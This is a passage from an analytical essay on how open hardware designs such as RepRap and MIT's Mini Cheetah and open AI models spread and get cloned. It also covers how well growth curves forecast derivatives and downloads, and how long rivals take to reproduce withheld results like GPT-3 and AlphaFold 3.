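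One line of descent became much more popular than the others. Make:'s *A RepRap Family Tree* traces it from the original Darwin printer of 2007 to Ed Sells's Mendel in 2009, then to three designs by Josef Prusa. Prusa's 2010 version needed fewer parts and half the printing time, and an experienced builder could assemble it in a weekend. The i3 followed in 2012. BQ, MakerFarm, Prusa's own company and others sold versions of it as kits or fully assembled.

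The move to factory-made printers undermined the case for exponential growth. If owners print the parts for new machines, each printer adds to the rate at which more can appear. A factory-made printer can usually print RepRap parts too, but its owner has little reason to do so when a friend can buy a finished machine cheaply. After that, sales depended on factory capacity and on how many people wanted a printer. (Whether some other curve would have predicted the slowdown is a question for the next section.)

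The public record of which printers derive from which also became thinner, because outsiders can't trace designs that companies keep private. The GPL had required early sellers such as MakerBot to publish the designs they derived from RepRap. Prusa Research stopped making open-source printer hardware with its Core ONE, according to Hackaday's *With Core ONE, Prusa’s Open Source Hardware Dream Quietly Dies*. In July 2025, Josef Průša declared open hardware in desktop 3D printing dead and blamed Chinese companies for patenting minor variations, according to Fabbaloo's *Josef Průša Declares Open Hardware Desktop 3D Printing “Dead”* (2025). His company competes with them, so his account isn't neutral.

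### Mini Cheetah: cloned from a thesis

Mini Cheetah is a four-legged robot weighing about 9 kilograms, from Sangbae Kim's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kim told IEEE Spectrum that the lab's larger Cheetah 3 was in use perhaps 1 per cent of the time, because a breakage could stop it for a month. Mini Cheetah could run for five hours a day. Its 12 identical actuators each contain a motor, a gearbox and control electronics. Benjamin Katz, who designed the hardware, used motors that cost $60 to $90 each, less than a third of the price of a similar model.

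MIT released the design in pieces. Katz described the actuator and the robot in a master's thesis, *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, submitted on 11 May 2018. MIT announced the robot in March 2019, and Katz's blog post *Hello There, Mini Cheetah* appeared at the same time. Katz also published circuit designs and the motor controller's software. In the blog post's comments, readers asked for the computer-aided design (CAD) files for the mechanical parts, which would have let a workshop start making the parts at once. Katz couldn't provide the files because of licensing.

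At least one reader, Josh Pieper, started building anyway. On 25 March, three weeks after the announcement, he asked Katz which grease to use in the gearbox. Five days later he was stuck trying to separate a similar motor's coils from its aluminium housing. Katz explained how to cut through the metal, and Pieper did it that day with a hacksaw, but wrote that anyone making more than one or two would want a milling machine. About a year after starting, he had a jumping robot. Atwell describes it in *The mjbots quad A0 Is a Small Quadruped Capable of Jumping* as similar to Mini Cheetah but fully open source.

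Chinese manufacturers were also quick. By 9 October 2019, a reader had sent Katz a video of a Chinese copy. Ten days later, Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019) reported a complete robot on the shopping site AliExpress for about $12,000. The first whole-robot clone therefore appeared no more than seven months after MIT's announcement and no more than 17 months after Katz submitted the thesis. The gap between the thesis's publication and the clone was under 17 months, since universities often put theses online some time after submission. In *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (2022), Katz recalls that copies of the actuator went on sale not long after the thesis went online, and copies of the whole robot within another six months.

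A product listing doesn't show that the product works. One Hackaday reader had bought two of the copied actuators and thought the motor and gearbox were acceptable but the control board useless. An actuator could draw 1 amp turning one way and 15 amps turning the other. Another reader claimed the Chinese robots couldn't yet take a step, even though MIT's walking software was public. These are only readers' comments, but they suggest the manufacturers copied the mechanical parts before they got the control right.

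The clone that Katz took apart in 2022 worked, and could do a backflip with a charged battery. Its makers had kept much of the original design, including feet made from squash balls and a three-piece upper leg, left over from an earlier plan, that Katz had already simplified in later robots. They cast the main leg and actuator structures in metal instead of machining them, which makes sense for a manufacturer that expects to sell many copies. They also added a sensor so that the robot could detect its joint positions when switched on, whereas the operator of an original had to put its legs in the right position first. Some changes, such as weaker belts, were for the worse. So within about three years of the first listing, at least one manufacturer was selling a clone that was in some ways a better product than the original.

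MIT built few Mini Cheetahs by commercial standards. In *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (2019), Katz describes building ten more after the first, for the lab and for loan to other research groups, and lists 12 papers about the robot or using it. Nobody has a count of the clones. Several sellers offered identical robots, and Katz couldn't tell whether they all came from one factory. Counting the listings therefore wouldn't show how many manufacturers there were or how many robots were sold.

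Interest in the actuator design has lasted longer than discussion of most models on Hugging Face. In 2025, hobbyist Caden Kraft designed a cheaper version for a robot arm because actuators of Mini Cheetah's type cost about $300 each, according to Hackaday's *A Budget Quasi-Direct-Drive Motor Inspired By MIT’s Mini Cheetah* (2025). *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (2025) presents another actuator in the same style, but its builders don't have to machine a bought motor as Pieper did. Neither project is listed as a fork in any database, so we know of the connection only because people wrote about it.

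### ALOHA and the SO-100 arms

Newer research robots can be easier to copy because builders can order most of the difficult parts. ALOHA is a workstation with two pairs of robot arms. A person moves one pair by hand and the other pair makes the same movements, which gives researchers examples for training a robot. Stanford researchers and their colleagues released it in April 2023, and its parts cost under $20,000. Trossen Robotics already sold the arms, and it also sells ALOHA kits. Google DeepMind and Stanford researchers published an improved version, ALOHA 2, ten months later. Because the two teams shared members, the ten-month gap is weak evidence of how quickly outsiders could build one.

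Mobile ALOHA, which puts the arms on a wheeled base, followed in January 2024 and cost about $32,000. AgileX, the Chinese company that made the base, later began selling a similar complete robot called Cobot Magic. A supplier has a head start in cloning a design like this because it already makes one of the most expensive parts.

The Robot Studio released the SO-100, a low-cost robot arm, with Hugging Face in 2024. An updated version, the SO-101, came out in April 2025. The parts for one arm cost roughly $100 to $130. An ordinary desktop 3D printer can make the structural parts, so the spread of cheap printers made the design easier to copy. Several companies sell the arms as kits. Other developers have used them in new robots, including LeKiwi, which puts an arm on a small wheeled base, and XLeRobot, which mounts two on a cart.

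| Design | First public release | Approximate cost | Early outside builds and clones | Known number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap Darwin | 2007 | €500 in parts | Cast copies on sale around Christmas 2007 | About 4,500 RepRaps and RepStraps by mid-2010 |
| Mini Cheetah | Thesis 2018; announcement March 2019 | $300 for each of 12 actuators | Pieper's actuator, March 2019; whole robot on sale by October 2019 | 11 at MIT; clones uncounted |
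| ALOHA | April 2023 | Under $20,000 | ALOHA 2, February 2024; kits from Trossen | No central count |
| Mobile ALOHA | January 2024 | $32,000 | Cobot Magic from AgileX | No central count |
| SO-100 and SO-101 | 2024 and April 2025 | $100 to $130 per arm | Kits from several companies; LeKiwi and XLeRobot | No central count |

The costs aren't directly comparable because some cover only parts and others cover a complete system. The dates are also less precise than those on a model hub. "First on sale" means the first listing that somebody noticed, and a laboratory may have built a working copy months earlier without announcing it.

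### What slows down a physical copy

Printing speed was not the main limit on how fast RepRap 3D printers multiplied. The RepRap wiki's *Doubling time* estimates that a Mendel, one of the RepRap models, could print a full set of its own plastic parts in 36 hours. At that rate, it could print about 120 sets in six months, but the number of printers in the community only doubled, on average, in that time.

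According to the same wiki page, if each generation took a week, including assembly, one machine would become more than 8 billion after 33 weeks. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of motors and electronics, and enough people who want a printer and will spend a week building one. Some contributors tried to shorten the cycle with smaller printers, quicker calibration and designs that needed fewer tools, but those changes would not have created more buyers.

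A builder first has to get the parts. A RepRap could make 48 per cent of its own parts by count, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. De Bruijn puts the figure at almost 90 per cent, but only for the mechanical parts that embody the most knowledge, which excludes the hot nozzle and the main electronics. Bowyer's team chose cheap and widely available components for the rest. At retail prices, materials cost about €500 for the Darwin and €350 for the Mendel, when the cheapest proprietary machine cost about $9,900. Mini Cheetah's builders had less choice, because the $60 hobby-shop motor that Katz used was out of stock by the time MIT announced the robot.

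A RepRap builder next had to assemble the parts, 73 per cent of which were fasteners such as nuts and bolts. The builder then had to measure test prints and turn adjusting screws until the new machine was as accurate as its parent. Copying a program doesn't normally add errors, but printers built from the same drawings can differ greatly in quality. Jones and colleagues argue that adjustment keeps quality from declining with each generation, provided the builder has a good measuring tool.

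For a manufacturer, the slowest part of copying a design may be preparing to make the first copy. Cast parts like those in the Mini Cheetah clone need moulds, which take time and money to produce. Each copy after that is much cheaper than a machined one. A new hardware design can therefore seem to spread slowly for a year and then become widely available soon after a factory starts production. An early count of hobbyists' builds would be of little use in predicting this.

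People with the same tools face fewer of these obstacles. In de Bruijn's survey, members of the RepRap community modified hardware more often than software, and expected other people to find the hardware changes easier to reproduce. Most respondents presumably had access to a 3D printer, so they could make a new bracket from a file almost as easily as install a program. The finding applies less to a robot that needs machined metal.

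A partial release makes a robot harder to copy, but how much harder depends on what is missing. The makers of the NeoRacer robot have not published its fabrication files, which a workshop needs to make the custom parts. Anyone else building one must draw those parts, find substitutes or buy them. Mini Cheetah's mechanical files had a similar gap, but clones still appeared within months. The thesis explained how the actuator worked, and a manufacturer that expected to sell robots for $12,000 each could afford to redraw the housing. The same omission could easily stop a student who wanted only one robot.

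Repeated builds by newcomers can show whether a release is complete enough to use. Students rebuild OpenScout, an open-hardware mobile robot, every year, and each group may find missing instructions or parts that are no longer sold. These rebuilds also complicate counting, because a university that builds one robot a year for five years adds five robots but only one institution able to build them.

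### Can robot datasets count the machines?

Hugging Face reported that the number of robotics datasets on its Hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, nearly 24 times as many. Many come from people who recorded their own robots with LeRobot, so the robot types named in the datasets appear to provide the missing count of machines in use. They are also better evidence of use than kit sales, because someone must assemble and calibrate a robot before recording its movements.

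However, the number of datasets can grow much faster than the number of robots. It equals the number of robot owners, times the share who upload, times the average number of datasets per uploader. If the number of owners tripled, the share who upload doubled, and each uploader published four times as many datasets, the total would rise 24-fold. The reported increase is therefore compatible with only a tripling of owners, but also with a much larger rise. Some robotics datasets also come from simulations, which need no physical robot.

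Counting the different accounts that have uploaded data for each type of robot would keep repeated recordings from inflating the total, and would give a rough minimum for the number of people or groups with a working robot. Many owners never publish anything, and a laboratory with 20 arms may use one account. The count could also be too high, because one person can have several accounts or upload a copy of somebody else's dataset under a new name.

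Kit sales could help turn this minimum into an estimate of the number of owners. Suppose a company has sold SO-101 kits to 400 different customers, and 20 of those customers, or 5 per cent, have published a dataset. If 1,000 accounts on the Hub have SO-101 data, that rate would imply about 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000 owners. But people who print their own arms may be keener to share their work. If the rate across all owners were 10 per cent, the estimate would fall to 10,000. Jones and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to guess how many RepRap builders had made their own electronics.

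The robot type is also an imperfect record of the design. The SO-100 and SO-101 are so similar that an owner can run one with the settings for the other. Commercial clones usually appear under the original's name, so the robot type helps measure how far a design has spread but doesn't identify who manufactured the clone. Derivatives such as LeKiwi may have their own type, so a search for SO-100 data would miss them even though they contain the same arm.

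Upload dates are more useful for timing. The first dataset from an outside account shows that someone other than the designers had a working copy by that date, which is hard to establish for Mini Cheetah's clones. Uploads don't show when a robot goes out of use. Analysts could estimate how many robots are still active by counting only the accounts that have uploaded in, say, the past 90 days, but they would miss owners who still use their robots and have stopped sharing recordings.

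## Which curve fits the spread, and can it forecast the rest?

Extending RepRap's early growth for a decade would have forecast billions of printers, and forecasts for open models have the same problem. Several equations may fit a model's first months equally well but give final totals that differ by a factor of ten or more.

In the equations below, N(t) is the cumulative number of derivatives or downloads at time t after release, and dN/dt is the number of new ones per unit of time.

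### Growth without a limit

The simplest candidate is the exponential curve,

N(t) = N₀e^(rt),

where N₀ is the starting total and r is the growth rate. It assumes that every existing derivative leads to new ones at the same rate, however many there already are. The total then doubles every (ln 2)/r and never levels off.

The Hugging Face Hub as a whole once grew exponentially. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports 74,970 models on the Hub on 1 October 2022 and growth of 3.16 per cent a week, which doubles the total in about 22 weeks. The Hub had 145,306 models 22 weeks later, close to double. At 3.16 per cent a week, it would have had about 56 million by late October 2026, but it had 3.19 million.

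The number of models on Hugging Face has grown more slowly than an exponential curve would predict, because its doubling time has lengthened. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) called the growth exponential because the first million models took more than 1,000 days and the second only 335. But going from one million to two million is a single doubling, and it took 48 weeks, compared with an earlier doubling time of 22 weeks. At the pace of the first seven months of 2026, the next doubling would take about two years.

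### Curves that level off

The logistic curve adds a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as the total approaches K, the eventual number of derivatives. The total reaches half of K at time t₀, and growth slows after t₀ at the same pace as it sped up before. The equation assumes that K is fixed and that new derivatives appear only through the influence of existing ones.

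The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new products, adds people who adopt without copying anyone:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N).

Here p measures outside influence, such as a launch announcement, and q measures imitation. Suppose K is 1,000, p is 0.03 a month and q is 0.4 a month. At launch, developers publish derivatives at a rate of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 a month, all because of outside influence. Once there are 500 derivatives, the rate is (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 500 = 115 a month, mostly because of imitation. If q were zero, the rate would be highest on the first day and fall from then on. Starting from zero derivatives, the total is

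N(t) = K(1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest family trees in their data and found S-shaped curves, which start slowly, steepen and then flatten. They compare these curves to adoption curves in other fields. The logistic equation, the Bass equation and the citation curve described below can all produce an S, so the shape alone isn't enough to determine why people made the derivatives. The evidence also comes from only the ten largest of a great many trees.

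*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bass model on a harder task, forecasting likes for 12 well-known language models. The researchers found 24 periods of at least ten days in which one of these models was on the Hub's trending list. They used the first five days of each period to forecast the next five. Bass came last of five methods. Its average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.58, so a typical daily forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.8. The best method, a machine-learning system that also uses the growth of similar models, was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The five methods ranked in the same order on forecasts of weekly sales for 86 Intel processors. However, the sample of language models is small, and forecasting the next five days is a different task from forecasting a year.

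### When derivatives have derivatives

A branching process separates people who start from the base model from people who start from someone else's derivative. It assumes that each derivative has a random number of derivatives of its own, with mean R. If the base model has X direct derivatives, the expected number in generation g is XR^(g−1). When R is below 1, the generations shrink and their sum is

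X + XR + XR² + … = X/(1 − R).

When R is above 1, each generation is larger on average than the one before, and growth is exponential until something stops it.

About 21 per cent of the fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' data came from another fine-tune, so R is about 0.21. Each direct fine-tune therefore adds an average of 1/(1 − 0.21), or about 1.27, fine-tunes to the total, including itself. The total depends mostly on X, the number of people who start from the base model, which the branching process does not predict.

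R is also easy to underestimate. In IBM's Granite tree, 128 of the 146 derivatives came from other derivatives, which gives R = 0.88. But this calculation gives a value below 1 even for a tree that is growing explosively, because in any snapshot the derivatives made from other derivatives are only some of the total. Many of the derivatives are too new to have any of their own. A fair estimate would include only derivatives above a certain age, such as a year, and count what people made from each in its first year.

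### The citation curve

Some papers collect most of their citations within two years, while others take decades. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed one equation for both. They assume that papers with many citations attract more, that interest fades with age, and that papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how novel and important other researchers find them. Written as a rate, the model is

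dc/dt = λ(c + m)P(t),

where c is the number of citations so far and λ is the paper's relative fitness. P(t) describes how interest rises and fades with age. It is a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail, so old papers keep collecting a few citations. The constant m lets a paper with no citations get its first one. Solving the equation gives

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. μ sets when the citations arrive, with a typical time of e^μ, and σ sets how spread out they are. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the total approaches a ceiling of m(e^λ − 1), which doesn't depend on μ or σ. Wang and colleagues set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper, so a paper with λ = 1 should end up with about 51.5 citations.

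For physics papers from the 1960s, fitting the curve to each paper's first five years of citations gave a predicted range for its total at year 30. The actual total fell within that range for 93.5 per cent of papers. The logistic and Bass curves, and the similar Gompertz curve, gave totals that were consistently too low, because in their equations new citations die away much faster than they do in reality.

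Wang, Mei and Hicks (a different Wang) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). For 14.75 per cent of papers, the fitted λ and μ were unreasonably large and the forecasts were enormously wrong. Overall, the curve predicted a paper's final citation count less accurately than simply using its early count as the forecast. The original researchers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the bad forecasts came from overfitting, where a flexible equation fits random fluctuations in a short record. They said that standard methods of discouraging extreme parameter values prevent this, and that their curve beat the simple forecast even without those methods.

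A later test by other researchers gives each side some support. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) fitted several models to the first ten years of citations to 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968, then forecast each paper's total at year 50. For the 36 per cent of papers that got most of their citations almost immediately, the most accurate forecast was no further citations. The citation curve was the most accurate for the rest, but its average error was about 40 per cent for the slowest-growing group, which contained many of the most cited papers. Two years after publication, those papers had no more citations than the others.

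The citation curve can be useful for scientific papers when a forecaster has ten years of data, but forecasters of open models usually have only a few months.

### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

On the citation curve with m = 1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and time in months, a model with λ = 5 has about 1 derivative after one month, 14 after three and 104 after a year, and its total levels off at 147. With λ = 6, it has about 2 after one month and levels off at 402. The forecast totals differ by a factor of 2.7, but the first-month counts differ by only about one derivative, which could easily be chance.

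More data is of limited help because μ and σ are also unknown. The last row of the table uses values chosen to imitate the first row.

| λ | μ | σ | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 12 | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 104 | 147 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 24 | 266 | 402 |
| 8 | 1.63 | 1.27 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 401 | 2,980 |

The curves in the first and last rows are practically the same for the first three months, but one ends at 147 derivatives and the other at 2,980. Nobody could tell from the data at month 3 which curve was right.

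The logistic curve has the same weakness. Suppose two models each have 50 derivatives and r = 0.5 a month, but the first has a ceiling of 1,000 and the second 10,000. The first gains 0.5 × 50 × 0.95, or about 24 derivatives a month, and the second about 25. Monthly counts of that size commonly vary by about five through chance, which hides the difference.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) describes when an S-curve can be extended safely. If the curve is known to be symmetric, its first half determines the second. If the ceiling is known, then as a rule of thumb, forecasts become reliable once the total passes a third of it. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more people than the population contains. Open models have no known ceiling, because nobody knows how many people might fine-tune one, and a single person can publish hundreds of derivatives.

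*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, adds that some researchers distrust any ceiling estimated before the curve reaches its midpoint. Programs that fit logistic curves also tend to make them level off as early and as low as the data allow. The citation curve can instead overestimate the total, because its ceiling depends on e^λ and a modest overestimate of λ makes the ceiling far too high.

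### Fitting the curve to fine-tunes

In 2025, Bhandari and colleagues applied the citation curve to open models, replacing citations with fine-tunes. They counted each base model's fine-tunes month by month and fitted λ, μ and σ. They conclude that the curve fits most models well and that the exceptions have unusual patterns or sudden jumps.

Their own parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes are much less encouraging. The ceilings below come from the formula with m = 1 and would rise in proportion to m.

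| Fitted λ | Number of models | Implied ceiling | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Marked as a failed fit | 10 | None | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Above 30,000 | 10 | A number with thousands of digits | Whisper-small |
| 14 to 69 | 19 | More than a million fine-tunes | Qwen1.5-0.5B |
| 9 to 13.5 | 11 | About 9,000 to 700,000 fine-tunes | ResNet-50 |

Even in the third group, many of the ceilings are implausible. The ceiling for Qwen1.5-0.5B is about 1.7 billion fine-tunes, more than 500 times the number of models of all kinds on the Hub in October 2026.

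All ten failed fits have the same values, λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, which are probably the program's starting guesses. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. Another likely reason is the models' age. All ten came out between July and September 2024, so none had much more than seven months of history when data collection ended on 18 February 2025. The method therefore failed on the newest models in the table, which a forecaster would most want to know about.

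The ten models with λ above 30,000 also have μ between 64 and 142. Since the typical time is e^μ, the curve predicts that most of their fine-tunes are at least e^64 months away, far longer than the age of the universe. A high μ in this formula means a late surge, although Bhandari and colleagues interpret it as an early one. For another 27 models μ is practically zero, which suggests that the program reached the lowest value its settings allowed.

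A curve with such parameters can still pass close to every data point. While the number of a model's fine-tunes is still accelerating, the program can match it with the very bottom of an enormous S-curve, but that fit doesn't show where growth will stop. A good fit to past months is therefore weak evidence that the curve can forecast later ones.

### A forecast of 1.3 billion downloads

Bhandari and colleagues also used the curve to forecast downloads, which can be checked against actual downloads. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Using at most 29 days of data, the researchers forecast that the model would reach about 1.3 billion downloads by 5 April, 75 days after its release.

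Lambert and Brand list 24.8 million downloads for DeepSeek-R1 on 23 May 2026, 16 months after its release. The forecast was 52 times that number, even though it covered less than a sixth of that time.

Both numbers come from the Hub's public download counts, so they should measure the same thing. Lambert and Brand filter out unusual spikes in some of their older data, which could lower their total, but an unfiltered record confirms the scale. The copy of the Hub's metadata in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) shows 5,575,355 all-time downloads for DeepSeek-R1 on 11 March 2025, day 50. Of these, 3,210,708 came in the previous 30 days, or about 107,000 a day. At that pace, the model would have had roughly 8.3 million downloads by day 75, so the forecast for that date was about 160 times too high.

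Counting derivatives wouldn't close the gap. On 2 February 2025, the Hugging Face user fdaudens reported 2 million downloads for the original R1 models and more than 6 million for over 800 derivatives. If the ratio of derivative to original downloads had held until May 2026, the combined total would have been about 100 million.

Bhandari and colleagues could in principle also have confused two of the Hub's counters, though there is no sign that they did. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, a researcher collecting daily data noticed that some models' totals went down, because the field named "downloads" covers only the last 30 days. Another field holds the all-time total. Adding up daily readings of the 30-day field would count each download as many as 30 times, but even 30 times 8.3 million is only about 250 million.

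The counts are therefore close enough to compare, and the forecast failed. Comparing it with total downloads across many models would have raised doubts at the time. In March 2025, the roughly 1,500 language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million lifetime downloads combined, and the forecast was for one model to reach nearly four times that number within weeks.

Extrapolating from growth at the launch can produce such a number. In a slightly earlier post, fdaudens reported 4 million downloads for DeepSeek's models and their derivatives, 30 per cent more than the day before. If that daily growth had continued, the total would have reached about 1.3 billion in 22 days. But daily downloads of DeepSeek-R1 itself were steady by then or soon after, averaging about 118,000 in the first 20 days and 107,000 in the next 30.

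### Unfinished curves, hits and successors

Even a better equation would have to be fitted to incomplete data. Most of the curves for open models are unfinished, so a forecaster who sees a model's growth slow in month 5 can't know whether it is nearing its ceiling or about to recover. More than three quarters of the downloads DeepSeek-R1 had by May 2026 came after day 50. The start of a curve can be missing too. Bhandari and colleagues had daily downloads only from September 2024, so they had to fit the curves for older models without the first months or years. They give this as the reason for the poor fit.

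Forecasters can test a method on models that are now at least a year old by using only data up to day 30 to forecast the count at day 365, then comparing the forecast with the actual count. This requires saved copies of past counts, since the Hub's page for a model shows only current totals.

Selection bias is a separate problem, because researchers tend to study successful releases. Laufer and colleagues plotted the ten largest trees, Bhandari and colleagues' table covers the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, and Zhou and colleagues used models already on the trending list. These samples can show how a successful release grows, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a new release will succeed.

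Suppose 100 models each have 20 derivatives after a month. Five of them eventually reach 5,000 and the other 95 stop at 50. The average final count is about 298, and the most likely is 50. A forecaster who studies only the five largest will expect the next model with 20 derivatives after a month to reach 5,000.

Newer models also displace older ones. The logistic and Bass curves assume that each release has a fixed ceiling, but a developer can lower it at any time by publishing something better. DeepSeek did this to its own model with an update, DeepSeek-R1-0528, which had 8.8 million downloads by May 2026. The citation curve allows for a gradual loss of interest, but it can't predict when a rival will launch. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that a better or more efficient version of a model is typically available well within a year.

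Displacement affects derivatives more than downloads, because automated software keeps downloading outdated models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this effect, the paper counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. Without such a filter, a curve that has to level off may underestimate an old model's downloads, even if it correctly predicts when people stop building on it.

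Interest can also return, and Wang and colleagues concede that their curve can't account for these "second acts". Citations to older superconductivity papers jumped after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. An old open model could have a similar revival if, for instance, someone found an efficient way to run it on phones, and no one could forecast this from its first months.

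### Forecasting a range

A more realistic forecast gives a range of outcomes based on what happened to similar releases, which forecasters call a reference class. They choose past releases of about the same size, from similar developers and with similar licences, and include the failures. Then they look at how much each one grew after reaching the new model's current age.

Lambert and Brand's download figures for four models show how such a range narrows. The models are GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text in images. The table gives each model's downloads at day 90 divided by its downloads at an earlier date.

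| Starting from | Smallest multiple | Largest multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| Day 7 | 4.0 | 104 |
| Day 14 | 1.9 | 22 |
| Day 30 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Day 60 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Lambert and Brand picked these four models as interesting cases, so they aren't a fair sample, and four are too few to show how extreme the results can be. If they were representative, a model with 100,000 downloads after a week could have between 400,000 and 10.4 million by day 90, and one with a million after 30 days would have between 1.5 and 7.4 million by day 90. A usable forecast would need data on dozens of models. Those data are becoming easier to get. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* announces a dashboard that the group updates daily.

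Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports this approach. Their best method combined data from a model's first five days, basic facts such as its developer and size, and the growth of similar models. Removing the similar models increased the average error by 13 per cent, while removing the basic facts increased it by 5 per cent. The method can also make a forecast before release, though the range is wider until the first days of data arrive. The researchers chose the comparison models by similarity, regardless of release date, so some forecasts may have used models that came out later, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

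Ranges need a different kind of scoring from single numbers. A forecaster could always be right by predicting between zero and a billion downloads, so a good score has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. Zhou and colleagues use pinball loss. If q is the value that the forecaster expects the outcome x to stay below with probability u, the penalty is

u(x − q) if x is at or above q, and (1 − u)(q − x) if x is below it.

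Suppose a forecaster says a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting fewer than 1,000 derivatives. If it gets 1,500, the penalty is 0.9 × 500 = 450. If it gets 500, the penalty is only 0.1 × 500 = 50, because the forecaster expected a result below 1,000. Setting the level needlessly high still increases the penalty whenever the result falls below it.

For a whole class of releases, the share that passes a given size is easier to forecast than the total or the average, which another hit can always change. When a power law has an exponent below 2, as in Wei and colleagues' network, the average doesn't settle as the sample grows. In that network, about one in eight models with at least 100 direct derivatives also has at least 1,000. If 80 new models reach 100 and the pattern holds, about ten should eventually reach 1,000, though the forecast can't identify which ten.

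## How long do others take to reproduce a result that was withheld?

Downloads and derivatives accumulate only after a developer publishes something, but other groups can still build an equivalent of a withheld result. The time they need is the capability lag. Partway through the release of GPT-2, independent developers published their own version of the largest model before OpenAI did.

The lag depends on what counts as reproducing a result. A group can get the same method to work, often on a smaller scale. It can match the original's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), perhaps with a different method. Or it can match the whole system, which is much harder to confirm because no set of tests covers everything a system can do.

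### GPT-3: seven months or 23

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. According to Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but the first successful deliberate replication, Meta's equally good OPT-175B, came out after 23 months. Researchers had to apply for its weights. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3.

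The 23 months overstate how hard GPT-3 was to replicate, because some groups that could have published an equivalent chose not to. DeepMind never released Gopher's weights and announced the model only in December 2021, so for a year outsiders couldn't have known that it had outperformed GPT-3. Cottier also found nine comparable models developed before OPT-175B, none with widely available weights.

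Unwillingness is only part of the explanation. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but hadn't realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. EleutherAI wanted to replicate GPT-3 but lacked the means. Its model had 20 billion weights instead of 175 billion and was trained with about a third of the computing. Cottier is 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory publicly matched GPT-3 on its own within two years.

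Replication became cheaper in the meantime. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

A group's experience also affects the cost. Cottier models the computing budget B as

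B = K × Q × C × D / U.

At advertised 2022 cloud prices, the calculations in GPT-3's final training run would have cost about $820,000 if the chips ran at top speed. A top laboratory that owned its chips, and so paid 30% of the advertised price, would have needed about $1 million if it ran them at half their top speed and used as much computing for experiments as for the final run. A less experienced team with rented chips might have paid 63% of the advertised price, reached 30% of top speed and used five times the final run's computing in total. It would have needed about $8.6 million. Cottier admits that this cost model is too simple, but it shows how practical know-how can change the price of the same result almost ninefold.

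### AlphaFold 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders caught up much faster with AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it on 8 May 2024 in a paper that described the method in detail but did not include the code. Other scientists could use the program only through a website that limited how many jobs they could submit each day. After many protested, Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request.

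By then other groups had their own versions. Baidu published HelixFold3 at the end of August, less than four months after the paper, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November, with its training code and a licence that allows commercial use. On PoseBusters, a test of how well a program places small molecules on proteins, Chai-1 scored 77 per cent and AlphaFold 3 scored 76. However, Chai-1 was not an exact copy, because its developers had added information from a separate protein language model.

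The previous version, AlphaFold 2, took longer to reproduce. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that a small academic team came close within seven months despite limited public information.

DeepSeek-R1 is a different case because anyone could use the model immediately. DeepSeek published the weights in January 2025 but withheld the training data and code, so outsiders had to reproduce the training from a written description. DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and training made the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

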